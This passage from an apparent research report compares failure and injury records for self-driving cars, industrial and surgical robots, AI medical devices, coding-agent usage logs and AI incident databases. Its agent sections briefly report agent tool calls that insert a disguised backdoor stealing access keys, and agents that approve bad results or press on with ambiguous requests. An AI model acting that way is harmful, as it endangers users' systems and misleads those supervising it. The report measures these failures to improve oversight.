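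Waymo's cars also differ from a Nissan in much more than who drives. They carry laser scanners and other costly sensors, rely on detailed maps and stay within areas the company has chosen. Professionals maintain them, remote staff provide advice when the software cannot resolve a situation, and Waymo designed them to keep to the speed limit. Their crash rate reflects all of these measures as well as the removal of the driver, so a company that removed the driver without the rest could have a very different record.

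Crash records can differ between companies at the same SAE level. Cruise's driverless cars were at Level 4, like Waymo's, but 29 per cent of their more serious crashes were side-on collisions, compared with 17 per cent for Waymo. Teoh and colleagues judged the car a definite or possible main cause in 22 per cent of Cruise's crashes and 16 per cent of Waymo's. Much of the difference may come from location, since most of Cruise's crashes happened on slow streets in San Francisco. An insurer would have learned little about either company from its SAE level alone. Cruise's decline after one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco also shows that a single crash can matter more to a company than its average record.

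A better test of autonomy would compare one company's cars with and without a safety driver. Espeland's slides allow a rough comparison for sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction. With no safety driver, the automated car struck the other vehicle in 8 of 242 such crashes. When a safety driver had deliberately switched the system off just before impact, it did so in 8 of 24. Safety drivers tend to take over when a crash is already likely, so the higher share does not show that they make things worse.

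Waymo runs cars with and without safety drivers, and 25 of its 89 possibly reportable crashes happened with a safety driver on board. It publishes mileage only for the driverless cars, so readers can't calculate a crash rate for the supervised ones. Even if they could, the comparison might favour the driverless cars, because companies tend to use safety drivers for new cities and untested software. A fair test would run the same software on the same streets and choose at random which cars carry a safety driver.

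## Injury and recall records of robots and medical devices

Official records document harm from factory robots, surgical robots and medical software. They rarely give a rate of harm, because almost nobody publishes how many hours the machines ran, but they describe how people got hurt and what they were doing at the time. The records also cover systems with and without a physical body, so they can help show whether a body only makes failures more harmful or also changes how systems fail.

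### Deaths and injuries around industrial robots

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths in 26 years, found by searching the US census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided" and then reading each account. In 32 of them, the robot hit the worker while moving under its own power. The number of deaths stayed about the same from one five-year period to the next, although yearly installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000.

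*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) uses the severe injury reports that employers send to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) uses insurance claims, 85 per cent of which involved medical care only or at most a week off work.

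| Study | What it counts | Total | Fixed robots | Mobile robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | US deaths, 1992–2017 | 41 | 34 (83%) | 7 (17%) |
| Sanders and colleagues | US accidents with severe injuries, 2015–2022 | 77 | 54 (70%) | 23 (30%) |
| Suresh and colleagues | Ohio injury claims, 2001–2020 | 1,076 | 937 (87%) | 64 (6%) |

Mobile robots make up a larger share of the deaths and severe injuries than of the ordinary claims, possibly because they do more harm when they hit someone. But the severe injury reports are also the most recent, and companies had more mobile robots by then. The reports cover only 32 of 54 US states and territories, according to *Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry*. Michigan, which had as many robot deaths as Ohio in Layne's count, is not covered.

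Sanders and colleagues found that fixed robots mainly cut off fingers and broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mainly broke legs and feet.

Many of the Ohio claims did not involve a robot failure. The robot had no power in at least 202 of them. About a fifth of all claims were for overexertion, such as a strain from lifting robot parts or loading a machine. Falls, slips and trips made up 11 per cent of the claims but 30 per cent of the cost, and five falls in construction accounted for most of that cost. Heavy equipment that is not automated causes the same kinds of injury.

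Injury rates are hard to find. Suresh and colleagues could not calculate any because they lacked reliable employee numbers. Claims fell by 51 per cent over the twenty years, and they suggest that better safety standards may have helped, but nobody can test this without a count of robots or working hours. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, a Korean study, allows a rough comparison between sectors. Manufacturing had 355 of Korea's 369 robot injuries between 2009 and 2019 and used 89 per cent of its industrial robots. It therefore had about three times as many injuries per robot as other sectors, perhaps because its robots were heavier or ran for longer.

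A count of robot injuries also leaves out the injuries that robots prevent by taking over dangerous work. EHS Today's *Industrial Robots Can Reduce Injuries* describes research on US workplaces from 2005 to 2011 that linked an extra 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers to about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 full-time workers.

### How an arm behind a fence can kill

Most industrial arms follow a written program inside a fenced cell. The fence protects people while they stay outside it, but they have to go in when something goes wrong. Layne found that someone was maintaining the robot in at least 24 of the 41 deaths. The share was 42 per cent in the first half of the period and 73 per cent in the second, when the accounts were more detailed, so the later figure is probably more accurate. In 12 of the 17 cases with details of the maintenance, the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or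 looking for a fault.

Suppose an arm removes parts from a moulding machine and moves whenever a sensor detects a finished part. If a part jams before it reaches the sensor, the arm stays still. It looks switched off, so a worker goes in and frees the part. The sensor then detects the part, and the arm moves while she is in its way. No component has failed, but the program has no rule about people because its engineers relied on a fence to keep them out.

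Layne describes similar accidents. One worker accidentally set off a light sensor, and a robotic platform struck them. Another was standing on a robot, looking for maintenance tools, when a moulding machine started its cycle automatically.

The standard protection is lockout, in which the worker cuts the power and puts a personal padlock on the switch so that nobody else can turn it back on. OSHA's technical manual describes a case without lockout in which an employee accidentally tripped a power switch while a colleague was servicing a robot, and the arm hit the colleague's hand.

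Even experienced operators need lockout. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) describes an operator with 15 years' experience, whom many colleagues considered among the best at working with the plant's two robots. In 1984 the operator entered a cell without shutting off the power, and a robot crushed them against a steel safety pole.

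Engineers are harder to protect during programming, because they often have to stand near a moving arm to teach it positions. In another of OSHA's examples, an arm moved erratically during programming and hit the operator. Layne cites findings from Japan and Sweden that many robot injuries happen during maintenance, testing, setup and programming, but neither he nor Suresh and colleagues give a separate figure for programming.

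These deaths fit the category of design errors, along with a failure to follow procedure. The arm's autonomy matters mainly because nobody may be there to stop it. In the first US robot death, in 1979, the arm kept working after it hit a worker, and nobody found the body for 30 minutes. Greater capability might help, since people would have fewer reasons to enter the cell if the arm could clear its own jams.

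### What changes without the fence

An arm behind a fence doesn't need to notice people. Without the fence, the robot has to detect people and avoid them, or move so gently that contact does not injure them. How well the second option works depends on the energy of the moving machine:

E = ½ × m × v²

A robot arm and its load with an effective mass of 20 kg, moving at 0.25 m/s, have about 0.6 joules of kinetic energy. A 3,000 kg automated forklift moving at 1 m/s has 1,500 joules, about 2,400 times as much. Limiting the arm's force can make it fairly safe, provided it isn't holding something sharp, but the forklift has to stop before it reaches anyone.

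The forklift therefore depends on perception, which adds a failure mode that the fenced arm did not have. Sanders and colleagues recommend collision-avoidance systems that detect individual hands and feet, because a sensor that recognises a standing person may miss a hand reaching into a machine. Layne reports that sensors still have trouble with poor lighting and objects of the same colour. A learned detection model can also lose accuracy when a camera moves, as the simulated robot-arm tests showed.

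Automated vehicles also still injure workers who are attending to them. Layne describes a worker who was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started again and crushed the worker. In one of the Ohio claims, an employee reached under an automated vehicle for a safety switch, and a wheel ran over his hand.

The Ohio data do not establish that robots are more dangerous without cages. Uncaged robots account for 336 claims and caged robots for 150, but in 55 per cent of claims Suresh and colleagues could not tell whether the robot had a cage. More people also work close to uncaged robots, so more injuries would be likely even if each hour of work were equally safe. The researchers classed 76 per cent of all claims as involving collaboration between a worker and a robot, but their definition covers common tasks such as welding and assembly, and many of the claims date from before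 modern collaborative arms were common.

### Humanoid robots and their missing standard

Cutting the power is the usual way to stop an industrial machine safely, but it can make a humanoid robot fall over. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US automation trade association A3, explains in ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) that a statically stable robot stays upright without power, while one that balances actively has to keep controlling its posture. An emergency stop could drop a heavy machine on the person who pressed the button. A safe stop might require the robot to sit down first, which takes time and working motors.

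No published ISO standard covers this hazard in factories. BSI, the British standards body, explains that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, the one for industrial robots does not address the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots does not cover industrial settings. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is at the committee-draft stage and covers robots that balance actively, whether on legs, wheels or anything else. Work began in 2025, and Franklin expects publication around May 2028.

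China has been faster to write standards. In early 2026 it released a national system of standards for humanoid robots that includes safety and ethics, according to Qazinform's *China releases national standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI*. In December its industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard that covers emotional dependence, privacy and intimate contact but not falls, according to Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026).

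The injury studies have no separate category for humanoids, and few humanoids were in use until recently, so a lack of recorded injuries would be weak evidence of their safety so far. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026) reports about 7,000 sales for industrial and professional use in 2025, compared with 542,000 industrial robots installed in 2024. Many of the humanoids went to research institutions or companies collecting training data, and carmakers were testing only a few in each plant. China alone made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to the ministry, though that figure may include consumer robots, which the 7,000 excludes.

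### Surgical robots

Surgeons control every movement of most surgical robots from a console. US reports of problems with these robots go to MAUDE, a database run by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Manufacturers must report certain events, while reporting is voluntary for doctors and nurses.

In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) used software to analyse the text of MAUDE reports from 2000 to 2013. According to the summary in *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, they found 10,624 reports from an estimated 1.75 million operations, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 device malfunctions. From 2007 onwards, the rate of reported deaths and injuries stayed at about 83 per 100,000 operations.

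| Malfunction | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Burnt or broken pieces of instruments falling into the patient | 14.7% |
| Electrical arcing | 10.5% |
| Instruments operating when the surgeon did not intend it | 8.6% |
| System or software errors | 5.0% |
| Video or imaging problems | 2.6% |

Most of the malfunctions in the table come from tools that heat up, wear out and carry current. Their effects also depend on the operation. In about 10 per cent of events, the team had to interrupt the procedure, most often to continue without the robot. An otherwise minor system error can therefore force a surgeon to change technique mid-operation.

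The rates also varied by specialty, with 233 events per 100,000 operations in cardiothoracic and head-and-neck surgery and 106 in gynaecology and urology, where surgeons used robots more often. The robots were similar in technology and autonomy, so the difference probably comes from harder operations, sicker patients or less practice.

Newer studies of particular devices also find many mechanical problems. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) identified 546 events in reports on hip-replacement robots from 2017 to 2021, and 56 per cent were hardware failures during surgery. *Robotic stapler use* (Giffen, Ezzone and Ekwenna, 2021) found that the most common problems with robotic staplers included misfires, broken pieces and staple lines that did not form.

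These records can provide little evidence about the effect of autonomy because the robots differ so little in it. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) graded the robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023 on a five-level scale. At Level 1 the surgeon keeps full control, at Level 3 the robot performs whole tasks under supervision, and at Level 5 it operates without a human. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* reports that 86 per cent of the robots were at Level 1 and 6 per cent at Level 3.

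A robot's autonomy level depends on what counts as a task. *Surgery 4.0* argues that eye lasers and bone-milling robots already work at Level 4, because they cut tissue in a programmed sequence once the surgeon has approved the plan. On the scale Lee, Baker and colleagues used, Level 4 means completing a whole procedure almost alone, so a robot that only mills the bone could be at Level 3. Either way, these machines are highly autonomous but do a very narrow job. Most of their risk comes from a wrong plan or from locating the eye or bone incorrectly, and a surgeon can check for both before cutting begins.

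### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

A recall can be a correction, such as a software fix, or a removal from the market. Most AI-enabled devices reach the US market through the FDA's 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one but does not require a new trial in patients.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared devices to the FDA's recall database. Sixty of the devices, or 6.3 per cent, had 182 recalls between them. Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors, 44 to a loss or delay of function, 14 to physical hazards and 13 to biochemical hazards.

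About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, which Lee and colleagues describe as roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Part of this difference may arise because many AI devices are new, and a device cleared last year can only have had an early recall.

Their survival estimates, which allow for devices' different times on the market, still show that recalls are concentrated early. The estimated chance of a recall is 3.4 per cent within one year and 8.2 per cent within five, so about two-fifths of the five-year risk falls in the first year. The comparison with other devices is only rough, because the figure for all 510(k) devices comes from a separate study of an earlier period.

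Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024 and found that 43 were recalled, after a median of 458 days. They also matched the devices to MAUDE reports and to safety notices from 18 European countries. The most common problems among recalled devices were use that differed from what the manufacturer expected (12 devices), software faults (11) and wrong or unexpected output (10). Some devices had several kinds of problem.

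Ren and colleagues write that use-related problems most often triggered recalls, but their data show only that the same devices had both use-related problems and recalls. This category is also broad enough that it could include a doctor misusing a good tool, a confusing screen, and a model used on patients unlike those in its training data, which are different kinds of failure with different remedies.

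Both studies found more recalls among devices without published clinical testing. Lee and colleagues estimate that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high without validation. Ren and colleagues found that 7.8 per cent of devices without a clinical performance study were recalled, compared with 2.6 per cent of devices with one. After they adjusted for other factors, the clearest remaining association was for devices with missing information on testing. The recall risk for these devices was 1.39 times as high, but the plausible range of 0.84 to 3.52 includes no effect.

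Neither study compares AI devices with conventional medical software, so neither can show whether learned models lead to more recalls than written rules. That comparison would need two groups of programs with similar functions, clearance dates and numbers of users.

### What the records miss

Some harm goes unrecorded. In Ren and colleagues' data, 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching report in either the US or the European database. Imperfect matching of device names may explain some of these gaps, but the gaps also show that a lack of reports is weak evidence of safety.

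Visible failures are also more likely to be reported. A surgeon notices when a piece of an instrument falls into a patient, but a radiologist who trusts a program that misses a tumour may never find out. Even if the tumour appears a year later, nobody may connect it to the software. MAUDE can therefore understate how common software errors are relative to broken parts. The recall figures have a similar gap, because Lee and colleagues could not count software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls.

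Deciding what counts as a robot accident is difficult. The census Layne used has no separate code for robots. Suresh and colleagues started with 2,399 possible claims, and their reviewers kept fewer than half. Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* reports that the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health had earlier counted 61 robot-related deaths in the US between 1992 and 2015. Layne, who works at the same institute, counted 41 over a period two years longer, but he thinks his keyword search may have missed some.

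Insurance data leave out most very large employers in Ohio, which insure themselves, and workers who do not file claims because they fear retaliation. An apparent fall in robot injuries could therefore come partly from changes in who reports them.

### Whether a body changes how systems fail

Some failures are the same in robots and in software, and only the harm differs. A waiting robot arm that starts when its sensor detects a part has the same kind of error as a payment program that resumes when a missing file arrives. The arm can kill someone, while a bank may be able to reverse the payment.

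Other failures need a body. A program that reads X-rays cannot drop a broken blade or fall over when its power fails.

The effect of having a physical body is harder to separate from the effect of the underlying technology. Layne judged that most of the deaths he found involved traditional industrial robots, and most surgical robots follow a surgeon's hand movements. Learned models in medicine mostly read images. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports that 78 per cent of cleared AI devices are in radiology. Comparing robot injuries with software recalls therefore also means comparing written rules and human control with learned models.

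Ren and colleagues' data provide a better comparison because every device in them uses AI. Of the 664 software-only devices, 14 (2.1 per cent) had a recall, compared with 29 (12.1 per cent) of the 239 that combined software with hardware. After adjustment for time on the market and other factors, the risk was 4.45 times as high with hardware (plausible range 1.92 to 10.66). If the software in both groups caused recalls equally often, about five in six recalls of the combined devices would come from the hardware or from how it works with the software.

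That assumption may be wrong. Software that controls a scanner has more ways to fail than software that marks a finished image, and makers can often fix a standalone program with an update that isn't classed as a recall. Ren and colleagues recorded mechanical, electrical and temperature problems among their devices, as expected if hardware adds failure modes. However, they did not report problem types separately for devices with and without hardware, so we cannot tell from their data how many of the extra recalls came from broken parts.

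## Usage logs and incident databases for software agents

Companies that run software agents can count the agents' actions far more easily than a factory can count its robots' working hours, so their logs hold the measure of exposure that robot and crash records mostly lack. The logs seldom show harm, though, because an error such as a wrongly paid invoice may come to light weeks after the agent has finished. Incident databases collect cases of harm, but nobody knows how many uses went well.

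### How much autonomy users give a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions with agents that run on the company's Claude models. In data from Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, the researchers could follow a session from start to finish. In data from the public API, which other companies use to build their agents, they saw only single tool calls, such as one command or one email, and couldn't join them into sessions. Anthropic was measuring its own product, and Claude made most of the ratings. For privacy reasons, the researchers could not read the underlying data to check these ratings, though they compared some with internal data.

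Anthropic measured how long each Claude Code turn lasted before the agent finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. The growth was smooth and did not jump when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks that users' growing trust, harder tasks and product improvements contributed along with better models. Running time is a rough measure of autonomy, since a faster model finishes the same unsupervised work sooner.

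Anthropic compares these times with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can do tasks that take people nearly five hours, and concludes that models can handle more autonomy than users give them, though it acknowledges that the two figures measure different things. METR's estimate is also for a 50 per cent success rate and is much shorter at 80 per cent, so users who keep an agent on short tasks may want it to succeed more than half the time.

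Users gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience, but they also interrupted it more often.

| Behaviour in Claude Code | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Let the agent run with no manual approval | About 20% of sessions | Over 40% of sessions |
| Interrupt the agent while it works | 5% of turns | About 9% of turns |

Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, because a person who approves every step has little need to interrupt. However, Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some new users may approve each step only because they haven't changed the setting. People who found the agent unreliable may also have quit long before their 750th session, leaving users for whom autonomy had worked.

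Interruptions are also weak evidence of good supervision. Users gave missing context or corrections in 32 per cent of them, but in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The logs can't show how many errors users missed, and missed errors were the main problem in the experiments on people checking an agent's work.

Claude Code sometimes stopped to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops), and in 11 per cent of stops to request approval before acting. Anthropic warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

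On the public API, people were involved in 87 per cent of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67 per cent for the most complex. If these agents failed more often on complex tasks, the logs alone would not be enough to tell whether the difficulty or the reduced supervision was the cause.

### Ratings of risk and autonomy

Claude also rated 998,481 tool calls from the API on two scales from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 means that an error would have no consequences, and 10 means that it could do substantial harm. A low autonomy score means that the agent appears to follow explicit instructions, and a high one that it operates independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. These groups are among the extremes it published:

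| What the agent was doing | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a disguised backdoor that steals access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Checking that a computer system is running properly | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Few groups scored high on both scales. Many of the riskiest groups were probably security tests, and Anthropic could not tell whether the cryptocurrency trades were real. If they were, their risk score of 2.2 looks low, because cryptocurrency payments are hard to recover.

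About 80 per cent of the calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, and 73 per cent seemed to have a human in the loop. The second figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes labelled calls as having human involvement when they had none. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions, such as emailing a customer, appeared irreversible.

That last figure depends heavily on whether it is counted per tool call or per run. If every call were equally likely to be irreversible, an agent that made 100 calls per run would take at least one irreversible action in 55 per cent of its runs, but some agents probably take many and others none. Sampling by tool call also gives most weight to long jobs such as coding, and software engineering made up nearly half the sample. An agent that reads one complaint and sends one reply has little effect on the figure.

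The risk score covers only how bad an error could be, and Anthropic did not report how often these actions went wrong. Its closest evidence on outcomes comes from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Better models could explain both changes, so the figures do not show that fewer interventions are safe.

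### Later data and outside measurements

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. It measures autonomy by who makes the decisions. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the decisions on how to carry out the work. A prompt typically set off around ten actions, and sometimes more than a hundred.

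Users with more expertise in the task delegated more and succeeded more often. The agent took about five actions per prompt from a novice and about twelve per prompt from an expert. Success was confirmed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, in 15 per cent of novices' sessions and in 28 to 33 per cent of sessions by users rated intermediate or higher. More autonomy was associated with fewer failures, but the users who delegated more also had more expertise.

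Claude rated both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user. A session that goes badly may therefore make the user look like a novice. The study also leaves out runs without a person in the conversation, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of use and which are probably the most autonomous.

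Independent evidence suggests that most businesses closely limit how much agents do without human intervention. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners about 86 agent systems in use or on trial. In 68 per cent of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Developers named reliability as their biggest challenge, and the interviewed teams often limited what an agent could do to keep control of it. Newer models sometimes broke systems that teams had built around older ones, so some teams kept running the old model. Pan and colleagues recruited participants partly through their professional networks, and describe their results as evidence of how teams work, not as fixed estimates for all agents.

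Data on the tools that developers give agents suggest that agents are becoming more autonomous. *How are AI Agents used?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers 177,436 publicly available agent tools released between November 2024 and February 2026. Tools that change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 24 to 65 per cent of monthly downloads. The number of tool servers that can make payments rose from 46 in January 2025 to over 1,200 a year later.

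Downloads show only what agents could do, since a developer may install a payment tool and never use it, or use it thousands of times a day. The 65 per cent also doesn't conflict with Anthropic's 0.8 per cent, since most changes to files are reversible. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* proposes a third approach, which scores the code that runs an agent without starting the agent. This would let an outsider assess an agent before anyone uses it, but it can't show whether the person who is supposed to approve each step reads what they approve.

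### Incidents coded by autonomy

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Its editors group third-party reports, many of them news stories, into incidents. By March 2026 the database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, according to figures in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, classified some of these incidents by the autonomy of the system involved. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* gives the totals for a first set of 100. Two people classified each incident separately, and others then reviewed the result.

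| What CSET coded | Incidents |
|---|---|
| High autonomy: no human involved in the action | 31 |
| Medium autonomy: a human oversees the action | 36 |
| Low autonomy: the system advises and a human acts | 14 |
| Autonomy unclear | 10 |
| Software only | 66 |
| Vehicle or mobile robot | 16 |
| Consumer device | 7 |

The autonomy counts add up to 91, so nine incidents have no level listed. CSET also coded causes, and an incident could have more than one. In 45 incidents, the system's behaviour did not match what its designers or operators intended; in 35, it could not cope with its surroundings or inputs; and in 16, people could not adequately monitor or control it. These categories roughly match, in order, wrong goals and design errors, performance limits, and failures of supervision.

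The totals don't show whether the causes differ by autonomy. That would require counting how many of the 31 high-autonomy incidents had each cause, and doing the same for the other levels. This would take little work because the database is free to download, but 14 low-autonomy incidents are too few to show anything but a very large difference.

The published descriptions of the coding don't include how often the two coders agreed before the review. The agreement rate matters for the autonomy ratings because a news report may omit whether a person was watching the system. If only one coder assumes that somebody was, that coder will rate the system's autonomy as medium and the other will rate it as high.

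CSET later revised the scheme and coded nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, when it stopped. In the new version, coders record separately whether the AI is embedded in a device and whether it can change physical objects. The AI in a camera that records whenever it recognises a dog, for example, is embedded in a device but cannot move anything. Coders describe the technology in free text. According to the instructions in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, they will probably not have enough information to complete this field and should then enter "unclear".

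A separate coding scheme, Goals, Methods, and Failures, is meant to record the technology and technical causes of an incident. Coders mark each label as known or potential. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) reports that 51 per cent of the labels in the first 41 incidents were only potential, and that the average incident had almost four technical causes. Many of these causes are therefore experts' guesses about what probably went wrong inside a system they could not examine, so they are useful for generating hypotheses but poorly suited to counting failure modes.

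The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to classify all the reports in the same database. Its developers say the model agrees with a consensus of experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but they have not yet published the evidence. The tracker's assessment of national security threats includes a rating for autonomy.

Shares of reported incidents can mislead, because a category's share can fall while its count stays the same. The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that the proportion of incidents caused by a lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021. Over much the same period, incidents involving systems that generate images, voices and video grew to around half of all those reported, many of them involving deliberate fakes. If 50 robustness failures occurred in each of two years while the total rose from 100 incidents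 to 200, their share would halve without any system becoming more robust.

### How incidents get into a database

Suppose a company does one million tasks with a script and 100,000 with an agent, and each fails harmfully once in 10,000 tasks. The script causes 100 failures and the agent causes 10. If journalists report one in a hundred of the script's failures and half of the agent's, an incident database built from their reports will list one incident for the script and five for the agent, even though the two are equally reliable.

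The database covers AI, so it would probably not include the script's failure. CSET told its coders to enter "maybe" when they could not tell an AI system from ordinary automation or written rules. If the agent in the Brazilian clinic had missed a mammography report and a patient had been harmed, the case could have qualified as an AI incident, whereas the same harm from the script would have counted as a software bug. Because the database leaves out most rule-based systems, researchers cannot use it to tell whether learned models fail differently from them.

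The same selection affects the comparison between software and machines. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* show only three incidents in manufacturing, compared with 82 in information and communication. Yet Ohio alone had more than a thousand robot injury claims, few of which would have made international news.

Repeated failures are also hard to count. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, explain that reports of crashes involving the same car model often lack the technical detail to tell one crash from another, so editors group them. Software raises the same question, since a chatbot with millions of users may mislead thousands of them in the same way. The faulty login check that Lovable put into more than 170 apps could count as one incident or as more than 170.

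Other collections, including the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, draw on similar public reports. The AIAAIC Repository also accepts incidents involving algorithms and automation. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) reports that the repository held 1,009 incidents in September 2024. The repository's wider scope makes it a better source for failures of rule-based systems, but a failure still has to attract attention before anyone adds it.

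### Failures in agents' own records

Researchers can avoid relying on press reports by reading traces, the step-by-step records of what agents wrote and did. The best-known scheme for sorting the failures found in traces is MAST, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2025 for systems of several agents working together. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarises it as 14 failure modes in three groups, found in more than 1,600 traces from seven agent frameworks. The groups are flaws in the system's design, such as unclear roles; misalignment between agents, such as conflicting objectives; and gaps in checking the result.

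*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports misalignment between agents in 32.3 per cent of its own traces. Among single failure modes, it reports approving a bad result in 9.1 per cent, going ahead despite an ambiguous request in 6.8 per cent, and stopping too early in 6.2 per cent. These figures match those that MAST's developers published, so they are probably MAST's.

The same paper also reports that agents using Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71 per cent of successful runs and 59 per cent of failed ones. A researcher who read only the failed runs might well have blamed the failures on repetition, which seems to be a normal part of exploring a problem.

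*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports shares of 3,211 failed runs, so they don't measure how often runs fail. Problems with a moderator or hierarchy appeared in 43 per cent of the failed runs, and in 33 per cent the agents failed to recover after fixing on an early answer. The mix changed with the set-up. Contributions that added little appeared in 14.7 per cent of failures in runs with seven agents, compared with 4.4 per cent otherwise. In one set of coding tasks, failures to handle unusual inputs were about nine times as common as elsewhere. A share from one system is therefore a poor forecast for another. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* similarly criticises MAST because developers can't tell from a system's design which of the 14 failures to expect.

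The underlying model also affects how a system fails. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found a distinct pattern of failures for each language model. *MASLab* (2025) tested a framework called AgentVerse on a small model, Qwen-2.5-14B. On a set of mathematics problems, 57 per cent of the failures were answers in the wrong format, and the rest were incorrect answers. A program can detect a format error at once and ask the model again.

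The step that caused a failure is often hard to identify. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports substantial disagreement among human experts and among repeated attempts by the same language model, and argues that a failure can have more than one reasonable explanation. In *MAESTRO*, language models disagreed about causes even when they judged the same material. Much of the published evidence on agents' failure modes comes from such judgements, so small differences in the reported share of each failure mode mean little.

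All these traces come from language-model agents, mostly on benchmark tasks. They show how failures vary with the task, the model and the number of agents, but they include no scripts for comparison.

### Fields that would allow a comparison

An incident record would need several things that present ones lack or record only loosely:

- The number of tasks or actions that the system completed in the same period, split by type of task, so that researchers can calculate a rate.
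- The technology, chosen from a fixed list that includes written rules, with the model's version and the tools it could use.
- The person's role when the harm occurred: whether they had approved the action, were watching, or had no way to stop it.
- Whether the system changed anything physical, and whether anyone could undo the action.
- The number of separate events behind the incident, and how many similar errors people caught in time.
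- How the failure came to light and after how long, since silent errors are the likeliest to be missing.
- The labels that two coders chose before they discussed the case.

To compare agents with ordinary software, incidents involving either would need to be reported on the same form and at the same threshold. If a script causes harm once in 10,000 tasks and an agent does so twice, researchers would need about 235,000 tasks of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Agents are used enough to make this possible, since Anthropic's June study alone covered about 400,000 sessions. Finding out which tasks ended badly is harder than collecting enough of them.

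CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* proposes a standard format and rules that would require organisations to report certain incidents. That would reduce the dependence on journalists, but, as with the US crash reports, compulsory reporting alone would not give a failure rate. For that, agent providers would also have to publish how many tasks their agents did, and at which level of supervision.

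## Accident investigations compared across technologies

Incident databases mostly contain what journalists could find out. Accident investigators can also read a machine's logs, interview the people who ran it and reproduce the failure in a simulator, so they come closer to explaining why a system failed and why nobody stopped it.

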